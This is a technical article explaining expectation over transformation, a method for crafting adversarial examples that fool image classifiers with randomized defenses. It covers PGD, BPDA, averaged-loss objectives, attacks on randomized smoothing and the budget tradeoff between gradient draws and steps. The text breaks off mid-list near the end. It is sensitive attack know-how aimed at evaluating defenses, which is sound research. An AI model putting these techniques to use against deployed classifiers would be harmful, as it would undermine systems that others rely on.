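# Expectation over transformation: averaging gradients to attack randomized defenses

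## Randomized defenses and the attack that averages over them

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method of attacking machine-learning classifiers whose answers depend partly on chance. Some designers try to protect a classifier by randomly changing every input before it is classified, such as by shifting an image a few pixels. An attacker can alter the image so that the classifier mislabels it under one shift, but the alteration may fail under the next. EOT looks for an alteration that works on average over many random shifts. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to make physical objects that a classifier mislabels from almost any viewpoint. Since 2018 it has also been the usual way to test defenses that rely on randomness.

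### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it while a person still sees what was there before. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early attacks of this kind to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to use gradients to construct such inputs for neural networks. NIST also notes that the field has a history of publishing defenses that were tested against weak attacks and then broken by stronger ones.

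The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change the input. Under the most common rule, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A typical ε is 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

A white-box attacker knows the full details of the model, including its architecture and weights. For a randomized defense, the threat model must also specify what the attacker knows about the randomness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the defense and the distribution of its randomness, but not the values the classifier will sample at test time. An attacker who also knew those values would face an ordinary deterministic network.

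The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient of L with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i))\big)$$

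The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then pulls the result back inside the budget. PGD-k repeats this step k times. A single step of size ε is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

There is good reason to trust PGD on deterministic networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would find much better perturbations. This assumes that the network has one gradient at each input, which a randomized network does not have.

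### Where a defense can put its randomness

A stochastic defense uses fresh randomness each time the model classifies an input. A draw is one sampled setting of that randomness, such as one shift or one noise pattern. Randomness is appealing because the attacker cannot know the next draw. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) also motivates it by treating attack and defense as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy for each player is in general a random one.

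Designers have put the randomness in quite different places:

- In the input. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarge a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size and pad it with zeros at a random position, which allows 12,528 patterns. A later defense, BaRT, has 25 kinds of transformation with random parameters for each, according to Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*
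- In the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The pruning method of Dhillon and colleagues sets a random subset of them to zero, sparing large ones more often than small ones, and scales up the survivors.
- In the weights. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, list weight noise and Bayesian networks among the methods of this type. With weight noise, the model perturbs its own parameters before it answers.
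- In the choice of model. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes a network that switches at random between alternative paths, so that successive inputs meet different models.
- In the starting state of a network that settles toward an answer over several steps. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, build a classifier from coupled oscillators and give them random initial states.
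- In a purification stage, where a generative model cleans the input before an ordinary classifier sees it. The version in *Stochastic Security* (2020) applies many small random updates, known as Langevin steps, to the image. Diffusion purification adds noise to the input and removes it with a diffusion model.

Randomness during training alone does not make a defense randomized in this sense. Omidi and colleagues train networks on a graphics card run below its normal voltage, which causes small random arithmetic errors. The finished model runs at normal voltage and gives the same answer every time for a given input, so an attacker has no randomness to average over.

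### What goes wrong with a single draw

Xie and colleagues showed that an attack can fail when it ignores a defense's randomness. They ran Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack on the image classifier Inception-v3 and cut its accuracy to 0% on images it had originally classified correctly. When they randomly resized and padded the same altered images first, the network classified 96.9% of them correctly. One-step FGSM did less damage to the undefended network but much more to the defended one, whose accuracy fell to 52.4% at the largest perturbation budget. They concluded that the iterative attack had fitted its perturbation too closely to one exact version of the network.

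An attacker who includes the randomization but computes each gradient from one draw can still move in the wrong direction. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel is +3 in a quarter of the draws and −0.5 in the rest. The average is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so brightening the pixel raises the loss on average. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with one draw per step it darkens the pixel three times out of four. As long as the derivatives stay like this, more steps move the pixel further the wrong way. Averaging enough draws before taking the sign gives the right direction. The numbers are contrived, and how often real networks behave like this is an empirical question.

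### The average and its gradient

EOT changes the objective. Write t for a draw, T for the distribution that draws come from, and L(x, t) for the loss on input x under draw t. The attacker maximizes

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,[L(x,t)]$$

the average loss over all draws. Each evaluation of the classifier is random but J is not: it assigns one fixed number to each input. *Stochastic Security* makes the same point about a classifier defined by its average output. So the attacker is back to an ordinary optimization problem, and needs only the gradient of J.

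If the draws have density p(t), the expectation is an integral, and the derivative can move inside it:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[L(x,t)] = \nabla_x\!\int p(t)\,L(x,t)\,dt = \int p(t)\,\nabla_x L(x,t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[\nabla_x L(x,t)]$$

The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients. This is useful because nobody can compute the gradient of the average directly for a large network, but averaging the gradients takes only ordinary gradients, one per draw. For a defense with finitely many draws, like the 12,528 padding patterns, the integral is a weighted sum, and the identity is just the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

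With continuous randomness, exchanging the gradient and the average requires some conditions. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, require the loss to be a continuous function of the input for every draw. It may have kinks, as most neural networks do, provided it is differentiable almost everywhere, but it may not jump. If the attacker averaged a plain error count, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each draw would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The average gradient would then be zero even where the true error rate rises smoothly with x. Because differentiation is a limit, the exchange also involves swapping a limit with an integral. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that this usually rests on the dominated convergence theorem or the Leibniz integral rule. For EOT, it is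 enough that some bound on the size of the gradient, which may vary from draw to draw, has a finite average.

The condition that real defenses are likeliest to break is hidden in the notation: p(t) must not depend on x. In activation pruning it does, since the chance of keeping an activation depends on its size, and its size depends on the image. Schulman and colleagues give the correct formula for such cases, which has a second term:

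$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim p(\cdot\,;x)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,t) + L(x,t)\,\nabla_x \log p(t;x)\big]$$

The second term accounts for how changing the image affects the probabilities of the draws. An attacker who samples a pruning pattern, holds it fixed and differentiates the loss gets only the first term. Omitting the second term biases the gradient estimate, and averaging more draws does not remove that bias. The bias may be small in practice, but the identity no longer guarantees that the average gradient points in the right direction.

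Where the identity holds, the attack itself is PGD with an extra loop:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Sample m fresh draws t₁, …, tₘ from T.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each draw at the current input and take the mean, $g_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x_i,t_j)$.
4. Update the input with $x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big)$.
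5. Go back to step 2 until k updates are complete.

EOT-m means EOT with m draws per step. An attack with k steps requires k × m gradient computations per input, which is called its gradient budget. The method is the same when the randomness is inside the network. *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) uses the same sampled mean, with t standing for noise in the layers.

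The mean in step 3 is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient for any m, even m = 1. Taking the sign in step 4 introduces bias, as the pixel example shows, which is one reason to use more than one draw. *Stochastic Security* put the usual number at about 10 to 30, and Habibi and colleagues used 20 in their main evaluation in 2026. The number of draws can matter a good deal. In *DRIFT* (2025), a study of another stochastic defense, the attack grew stronger at every perturbation budget as m went from 5 to 10 to 20.

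### From a plastic turtle to a test of defenses

Earlier work had found that adversarial images often stop working when photographed from a new angle or in different light, and some took this as a sign that real systems were safe. In 2017, Athalye and colleagues set out to make adversarial objects that keep working under such changes, not to break defenses. They treated angle, lighting and camera noise as the random transformation t, and maximized the average log-probability of a wrong label chosen in advance. Instead of setting a fixed pixel budget, they subtracted a penalty for the average visible difference between the altered object and the original.

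For three-dimensional objects, the attacker controls the surface texture, and t renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a linear combination of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The team averaged over batches of 40 poses. Because new poses took a lot of computation, they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

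On 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. The team then 3D-printed a turtle with a texture designed to be classified as "rifle" and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier answered "rifle" for 82 of them, gave some other wrong answer for 16 and recognized a turtle in 2. A baseball disguised as an espresso was less effective, with 59 photographs classified as espresso and 10 as a baseball. The method cannot defeat every random transformation. In the paper's example, a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, so no perturbation could work. But the classifier would also lose its accuracy, which limits how much randomness a defender can add.

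The paper also pointed out that EOT should defeat defenses that randomly transform their input. If anything, the attacker is better placed than with a physical object, because a white-box attacker knows the defense's distribution of transformations exactly, while the distribution of angles and lighting for an object has to be guessed.

In a 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, all accepted at the same machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which stopped gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless, without eliminating the adversarial examples. The gradient could be missing or wrong ("shattered"), vanish or explode in a very deep computation, or be "stochastic", changing with the defense's randomness so that a single sample misestimates it. Their new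 attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, though the attack on activation pruning had targeted a faulty implementation of the defense and had to be fixed later.

Random resizing and padding is the clearest case for EOT. Xie and colleagues wrote that attacking all 12,528 patterns together was "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack used a small, fixed set of patterns and left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy. The 2018 paper attributed this result to the attack overfitting to its fixed set. When the attack sampled new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws. The attacker therefore never needed to handle every pattern at once. The comparison does not show that averaging caused the drop, though, since an attack with one new draw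 per step would also avoid the fixed set.

### BPDA, for gradients that are missing

The same paper also introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which attackers often combine with EOT. BPDA runs the input through the real defense but, when computing the gradient, replaces any component that lacks a useful derivative with a similar one that has it. If the component is a preprocessing step that changes the image only a little, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which means the gradient calculation skips that step.

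BPDA supplies a usable gradient when the one within a single draw is missing or useless, while EOT handles gradients that differ from draw to draw. Guo and colleagues proposed five input transformations as defenses, which required different combinations of the two methods. Random cropping and rescaling is differentiable, so EOT was enough. JPEG compression and reduced color depth involve rounding but no randomness, so the 2018 paper used BPDA alone. The two strongest transformations, one that deletes random pixels and smooths over the gaps and one that rebuilds the image from patches of clean images, are both random and non-differentiable. The attack needed BPDA inside each draw and EOT across draws against these two, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

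BPDA introduces an error that averaging over more draws does not correct, because the substitute's gradient is wrong in every draw. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) warn in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that BPDA in many cases weakens attacks unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

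## What the attacker should average: losses, probabilities or logits

EOT usually averages the loss over random draws, but an attacker can average the logits or probabilities instead. For each draw, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss depends on the logarithm of the true class's probability. Softmax and the logarithm are both nonlinear, so averaging the logits, the probabilities or the losses gives three different objectives. The choice determines which draws most influence the attack's gradient, and whether the attack targets the decision rule that the defender actually uses.

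### Four objectives

Write z_j(x, t) for the logit of class j under draw t, p_j(x, t) for its probability and y for the true class. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y. It is 0 when the classifier is certain of the true class and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The attacker can maximize any of these:

- Expected cross-entropy, which averages the losses: $J_{\text{loss}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_t[-\log p_y(x,t)]$.
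- The loss of the mean probability: $J_{\text{prob}}(x) = -\log \mathbb{E}_t[p_y(x,t)]$.
- The loss of the mean logits: $J_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbb{E}_t[z(x,t)]\big)_y$.
- The expected margin: $J_{\text{margin}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_t[z_c(x,t) - z_y(x,t)]$, where c is the wrong class with the highest mean logit. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, call this the linear loss.

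If the attacker samples only one draw per step, the three cross-entropy objectives give the same gradient, because there is nothing to average.

### Matching the defender's rule

A defender who classifies each input under several draws needs a rule for combining the results. Sitawarin and colleagues' defense averages the softmax probabilities and predicts the class with the largest average. J_prob is exactly this classifier's cross-entropy loss. The defense in *Stochastic Security* averages logits instead, and the attack on it uses the loss of the mean logits. The expected margin also suits this defense because it is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher mean logit than the true class. Other defenders take a majority vote, which none of the four objectives matches exactly.

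Expected cross-entropy is the average loss of a defender who answers from one fresh draw. Even for this defender, it can mislead the attacker, because a single draw can have an enormous loss but counts as at most one error. Suppose there are two classes and three equally likely draws, and the attacker must choose between two altered images. The true class gets probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.000001 across the three draws with image A, and 0.4 on every draw with image B.

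| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws misclassified | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 4.61 | 0.92 |
| Mean probability of the true class | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Expected margin | 1.54 | 0.41 |

An attacker who maximizes expected cross-entropy picks image A, although the attack fails on two draws out of three. A defender who averages probabilities still classifies A correctly but gets B wrong. A defender who averages logits gets both wrong, and A by the wider margin, because A's one extreme logit outweighs the other two.

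An attacker can sometimes do better by averaging a different quantity from the one the defense averages. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked their own defense, which averages probabilities, and had more success when they averaged logits. They attribute this to less noisy gradients.

### How much weight each draw gets

The gradients show where each objective directs the attack. With two classes, let s_t = z_y − z_c be the log-odds of the true class under draw t, so that p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−s_t)). All four objectives depend on the image only through these log-odds. Each gradient is therefore an average, over draws, of some weight times −∇s_t, the direction that lowers the log-odds of the true class in that draw. Write σ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, p̄ for the mean probability and s̄ for the mean log-odds. Since the derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), the chain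 rule gives

$$\nabla J_{\text{loss}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(1-p_t)(-\nabla s_t)\big], \qquad \nabla J_{\text{prob}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{\bar p}(-\nabla s_t)\Big]$$

$$\nabla J_{\text{logit}} = \big(1-\sigma(\bar s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_t[-\nabla s_t], \qquad \nabla J_{\text{margin}} = \mathbb{E}_t[-\nabla s_t]$$

Now take three draws that give the true class probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. The classifier is confidently right on one draw, undecided on another and confidently wrong on the last. The mean probability is 0.5 and the mean log-odds is 0. Before division by three, the weights are:

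| Objective | Weight formula | Draw at 0.99 | Draw at 0.5 | Draw at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Loss of mean probability | p(1 − p)/p̄ | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Loss of mean logits | 1 − σ(s̄) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Expected cross-entropy puts about two-thirds of its weight on the draw that the classifier already gets wrong, where there is almost nothing left to gain. The loss of the mean probability puts about 93% on the undecided draw. The draw at 0.01 gets little weight because pushing its probability toward 0 barely lowers the average. The draw at 0.99 gets equally little because softmax is so flat there that a small change in the logits hardly moves the probability. This is a drawback if the attacker needs to fool the classifier on that draw. Averaging logits avoids the problem by weighting all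 draws equally.

PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so only the relative weights matter. With two classes, the loss of the mean logits and the expected margin therefore produce identical steps. With more classes the steps can differ, because the loss of the mean logits raises every wrong class in proportion to its softmax probability, while the margin raises only the strongest wrong class. In all four cases, a draw's influence also depends on the size of its gradient ∇s_t.

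This fault appears when the attacker lowers the log-probability of the true class. The original EOT attack by Athalye and colleagues avoids it because it raises the average log-probability of a target class, so the weight on each draw is 1 minus the target's probability. If the wrong class is the target in the three-draw example, the weights are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, the reverse of the untargeted case. Draws on which the attack still fails therefore get the most weight, which suits an object that must be misclassified from every angle.

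### Which sampled gradients are unbiased

A gradient estimated from m draws is correct on average, or unbiased, for expected cross-entropy under the conditions in the previous section, because the average is the outermost operation. The same holds for the expected margin when the wrong class c is fixed. Sitawarin and colleagues describe the gradient of their linear loss as unbiased because the loss is linear, but they choose c as the class with the highest average logit, and a maximum is not linear. If two wrong classes are nearly tied, the choice of c will vary between samples, and the sampled maximum will be too high on average.

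The loss of the mean probability and the loss of the mean logits both apply a nonlinear function after averaging, so their sampled gradients are biased. For the mean probability, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. Let p̂ be the mean of p_y over m sampled draws. Because −log is a convex function,

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \hat p\,] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}[\hat p\,] = J_{\text{prob}}(x)$$

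The sampled loss is too high on average, so the attack looks more successful than it is. To see by how much, expand the logarithm around the true mean p̄:

$$-\log\hat p \approx -\log\bar p - \frac{\hat p-\bar p}{\bar p} + \frac{(\hat p-\bar p)^2}{2\bar p^2}$$

The middle term averages to zero. The average of (p̂ − p̄)² is the variance of a mean of m independent draws, Var(p_y)/m, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\hat p\,] - J_{\text{prob}}(x) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_y)}{2m\,\bar p^2}$$

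Domke and Sheldon (2018) proved in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* that, for any positive quantity that meets two mild conditions, m times the gap approaches the variance divided by twice the squared mean as m grows. Doubling the draws therefore halves the gap once m is large. If the three probabilities in the example are equally likely, the formula gives 0.32/m, or about 0.03 for ten draws. It underestimates the gap when m is very small. The exact gap is 1.08 with one draw and 0.42 with two.

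The error never grows as the attacker adds draws. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) proved this in work on training generative models, where the log of a sample mean also appears. With one draw, the average sampled loss is the expected cross-entropy, and it falls toward J_prob as m rises. The error is largest where the draws disagree, so when m is small the attacker can raise the loss partly by making them disagree more. Unlike the bias from BPDA, this error disappears with enough draws.

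The work of Burda and colleagues also gives another way to write the sampled gradient, which holds for any number of classes:

$$\nabla_x(-\log\hat p) = \sum_{j=1}^m w_j\,\nabla_x\big(-\log p_y(x,t_j)\big), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_y(x,t_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^m p_y(x,t_i)}$$

So the attacker computes the ordinary cross-entropy gradient for each draw, then weights it by that draw's share of the total true-class probability. Draws that already give the wrong answer get almost no weight. In the example, the shares are 0.66, 0.33 and 0.007.

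The Jensen bias matters little for standard PGD. The gradient of −log p̂ is −∇p̂ divided by p̂. Because p̂ is positive, this gradient has the same direction as −∇p̂, which is an unbiased estimate of the direction that lowers the mean probability. An attack that uses only signs, or that rescales every gradient to a fixed length, therefore takes the same step with or without the logarithm. The bias affects attacks that add up raw gradients over many steps, because samples with an unusually low p̂ then get too much weight. Taking signs introduces a separate bias under every objective, as the pixel example in the previous section showed.

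### The attack on smoothed classifiers

The argument for averaging probabilities comes mainly from work on randomized smoothing. This defense adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and answers with the class that the base network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

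$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Length is Euclidean, measured over all pixels. The guarantee is useful for judging attacks because no attack within a given radius can push accuracy below the share of images certified at that radius, apart from small sampling errors. An attack that lowers accuracy almost to that share must be nearly as strong as possible.

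In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) defined a soft version of the smoothed classifier, which averages the base network's softmax probabilities over the noise. Their attack maximizes the cross-entropy of that averaged output, which is J_prob. Their notation labels the solution found by maximizing expected cross-entropy "wrong". In their account, that solution is an adversarial example for the base network that survives noise, while J_prob attacks the smoothed classifier itself. They add that Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks based on expected cross-entropy and found them ineffective.

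To compute the gradient, Salman and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities for up to 128 noisy copies of the input and differentiated the negative log of the average. They acknowledged that this estimate is biased, but it gave their strongest attacks. With one noisy copy, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network without noise. As they added copies, accuracy under attack fell closer to the certified lower bound.

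They also trained networks on adversarial images from this attack. On ImageNet, at a radius of about 0.5, the best certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56%. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, this training gave higher certified accuracy than training on attacks against the base network alone. Certified accuracy does not depend on the strength of any attack, so a weak evaluation cannot explain the gain. The results support attacking the smoothed classifier rather than its base network, but the experiments did not include training with expected cross-entropy.

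### Why hard votes need a smooth stand-in

The smoothed classifier in these experiments counts votes instead of averaging probabilities. Like the plain error count in the previous section, a single vote has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so averaging these gradients over draws gives the attacker no direction.

Salman and colleagues show that J_prob also follows from smoothing the vote. They multiply the logits by β before applying softmax. As β grows, the largest probability approaches 1 and the others 0, so the output approaches a hard vote. Setting β = 1 gives the network's ordinary probabilities, and minimizing their mean is the same as maximizing J_prob, because the logarithm does not change which image is best.

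With two classes, the weight on a draw is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the true-class probability after scaling by β. In the three-draw example, each confident draw gets about 4% of the undecided draw's weight at β = 1 and 73% at β = 0.25. As β approaches 0, the weights become equal, as they are for the expected margin. At β = 4, the confident draws get almost no weight. A large β brings the objective closer to the real vote but leaves fewer draws with a usable gradient. Salman and colleagues left open whether changing β would make the attack stronger.

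The averaged probabilities can also disagree with the vote. If the true class gets probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01 in three draws, its mean is 0.37, but it still wins the vote two to one. An attacker should therefore check success with the defender's rule. Salman and colleagues did this and found that images optimized against the averaged probabilities also worked well against the vote.

Gaussian noise allows a way around the zero gradient. Treat the noisy image, instead of the noise, as the random draw. Its distribution then depends on x, and the second term in Schulman and colleagues' formula supplies the gradient:

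$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta[F_y(x+\delta)] = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,F_y(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here δ is the noise and F_y can be a probability or a hard vote. The estimate is unbiased and doesn't require the network's gradient. But when Salman and colleagues tried it with the network's probabilities, the attack was quite weak, and they suspected the estimate's variance was too high.

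## How many samples are needed: gradient variance and the gradient budget

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between the number of draws per step and the number of steps. Averaging more draws makes each step's gradient more accurate but leaves fewer steps. The best division depends on how much the gradient varies from draw to draw compared with its mean. Successive steps also average out noise, so the division often matters less than one might expect.

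### How averaging reduces gradient variance

Take one coordinate of the gradient, such as the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel. Across draws it has a mean μ, which is what the attacker wants to know, and a standard deviation σ. Write g_j for its value in draw j. The draws are independent, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, and dividing the sum by m divides the variance by m²:

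$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m g_j\Big)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^m \mathrm{Var}(g_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The standard deviation of the average is σ/√m, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws.

*DIGN* (2026), a paper on a noise-based defense, derives the same result for the whole gradient. Let V be the variance summed over all coordinates and ‖μ‖ the length of the mean gradient. An average over m draws has an expected squared error of V/m, or V/(m‖μ‖²) relative to the mean gradient's squared length. If μ/σ is 0.1 for every pixel, then V/‖μ‖² is 100, and an attacker needs 1,000 draws to bring the relative squared error down to 10%.

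The attacker can estimate both V and ‖μ‖ at a given image. The spread of the sampled gradients gives V. The length of the averaged gradient tends to overestimate ‖μ‖ because noise adds to it. Its expected square is ‖μ‖² + V/m, which in this example is six times ‖μ‖² with 20 draws. The inner product of gradients from two independent draws avoids this problem because it equals ‖μ‖² on average, an identity given in *DIGN*.

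### The chance that a signed step goes the wrong way

PGD doesn't need an accurate gradient, only one with the right signs. Suppose μ is positive. By the central limit theorem, the average of many draws roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√m. The sign is wrong when the average falls below zero, which happens with probability

$$q=\Phi\Big(-\frac{\sqrt m\,\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

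where Φ is the normal distribution function. *Dissecting Adam* (2017), a study of a popular training method, contains an equivalent formula for noisy training gradients. The net progress of a signed step is the chance of a right move minus the chance of a wrong one, or 1 − 2q. For μ/σ = 0.1, this gives:

| Draws per step | Chance of a wrong-way step | Net progress, as a share of a noiseless step |
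|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 8% |
| 20 | 33% | 35% |
| 100 | 16% | 68% |
| 400 | 2% | 95% |

So an attack with 20 draws, a typical number in published evaluations, would still move such a pixel the wrong way a third of the time. With one draw, it would do so nearly half the time.

The formula can be far off when m is small and the draws are skewed. In the first section's example, the derivative was +3 in a quarter of the draws and −0.5 in the rest, so μ/σ is about 0.25. For a single draw, the formula gives a 40% chance of error, but the true chance is 75%. With 20 draws, the formula gives 13% and the true chance is 9%.

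### Why more steps can replace more draws

A pixel that moves the wrong way on 46% of steps still drifts in the right direction over many steps. We can model its perturbation as a biased random walk that starts at 0 and stays between −ε and +ε. Each step moves it by α, toward the correct bound with probability 1 − q and away from it with probability q. If a step would take it past a bound, the projection sets it to that bound. We also assume that μ and σ stay constant throughout.

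The average movement per step is α(1 − 2q). When √m·μ/σ is small, Φ is nearly a straight line, and this becomes

$$\alpha(1-2q)\;\approx\;\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\alpha\,\sqrt m\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\;\approx\;0.8\,\alpha\sqrt m\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

After k steps, the pixel has drifted by about 0.8·α·k·√m·μ/σ, while the random part of its movement has a standard deviation of about α√k. The ratio of drift to noise is therefore

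$$0.8\,\sqrt{k\,m}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

The step size has cancelled, and k and m appear only as their product, the gradient budget. One hundred steps with one draw and five steps with 20 draws have the same ratio. They cover the same distance only if the attacker also adjusts the step size. Drifting by ε takes about εσ/(0.8·α·√m·μ) steps, and multiplying by m gives the number of gradients:

$$k\,m\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma\,\sqrt m}{0.8\,\alpha\,\mu}$$

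If α grows in proportion to √m, this total no longer depends on m.

After many steps between the bounds, the walk settles into a distribution in which each position is (1 − q)/q times as likely as the neighboring position farther from the correct bound. The last column of the next table gives the pixel's average position in that distribution, where 100% means it is always at the correct bound. The budget is ε = 8/255 and μ/σ is again 0.1.

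| Draws per step | Step size | Average steps to drift by ε | Gradients used | Long-run average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5/255 | 200.9 | 201 | 65% |
| 4 | 1/255 | 50.5 | 202 | 68% |
| 16 | 2/255 | 12.9 | 206 | 73% |

The equality is only rough. Larger steps land the pixel exactly on the bound more often, so the attack with 16 draws ends slightly closer to the bound. A single-draw attack needs a step size of about 0.37/255 and about 270 gradients to match the 16-draw attack's 73%.

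The step size matters much more. With one draw and a step size of 2/255, the pixel's average position is 26% of the way to the bound, however many steps the attack takes. An experimenter who keeps the step size at 2/255 and raises m from 1 to 16 would see a large improvement and attribute it to the averaging, although smaller steps alone would have achieved most of it.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports this pattern in real attacks. In attacks on randomized smoothing on ImageNet, with step sizes from 0.5/255 to 4/255, PGD without averaging worked better with small steps, while EOT needed larger ones. Another test estimated gradients for a network with a discontinuous activation function by adding Gaussian noise to the input. Averaging converged much faster per step, but single draws with small steps and averaged draws with large steps gave almost the same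 curve of accuracy against the total number of gradients. The paper also reports breaking several published defenses with one draw per step. Optimizers that carry gradients over from earlier steps make further use of this averaging across steps.

### Where the trade between steps and draws breaks down

The trade relies on progress per step growing with √m, but this growth stops because a signed step can't be more than 100% right. The straight-line approximation reaches 100% at m = πσ²/(2μ²), or 157 draws when μ/σ is 0.1. Two studies of neural-network training, where batch size plays the role of m, found the same limit. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) shows that the drift of signed updates grows with the square root of the batch size until it saturates at a critical size. *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* (2024) gives πσ²/(2μ²) as the scale below which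 its small-batch formula for the best step size holds. When m is well above this value, extra draws add little to each step but still use up the gradient budget.

When draws are skewed so that most point the opposite way from the mean, some averaging within each step is essential, and smaller steps can't replace it. In the pixel example from the first section, a single-draw attack drifts toward the wrong bound at any step size. Using three draws per step lowers the chance of a wrong-way step from 75% to 42%, which is enough to reverse the drift.

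μ and σ don't stay fixed as assumed, because the loss is curved and its gradient changes as the image changes. If an attack takes a few large steps, even a gradient estimated accurately at the start of a step may be wrong by the end of it. Taking many small steps keeps the direction up to date, even if each one is noisy. An attack also needs at least ε/α steps to move a pixel to its bound, however accurate its gradients are.

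For the same number of gradients, using more draws per step can be faster than taking more steps. Steps have to run one after another, but a graphics processor with spare memory can compute all m gradients of a step in parallel. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* points out that the draws also have to run one after another if memory is already full. In that case, k × m is a fair measure of running time as well.

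### What convergence theory guarantees

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved a convergence rate that separates the effect of steps from the effect of noise. Their theorem is about minimizing a function f, which for an attacker is −J, the negative of the average loss. It assumes that:

- f has a lower bound, and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
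- Each sampled gradient is unbiased, and its variance is at most V.
- The search has no constraints, so there is no perturbation budget and no projection.

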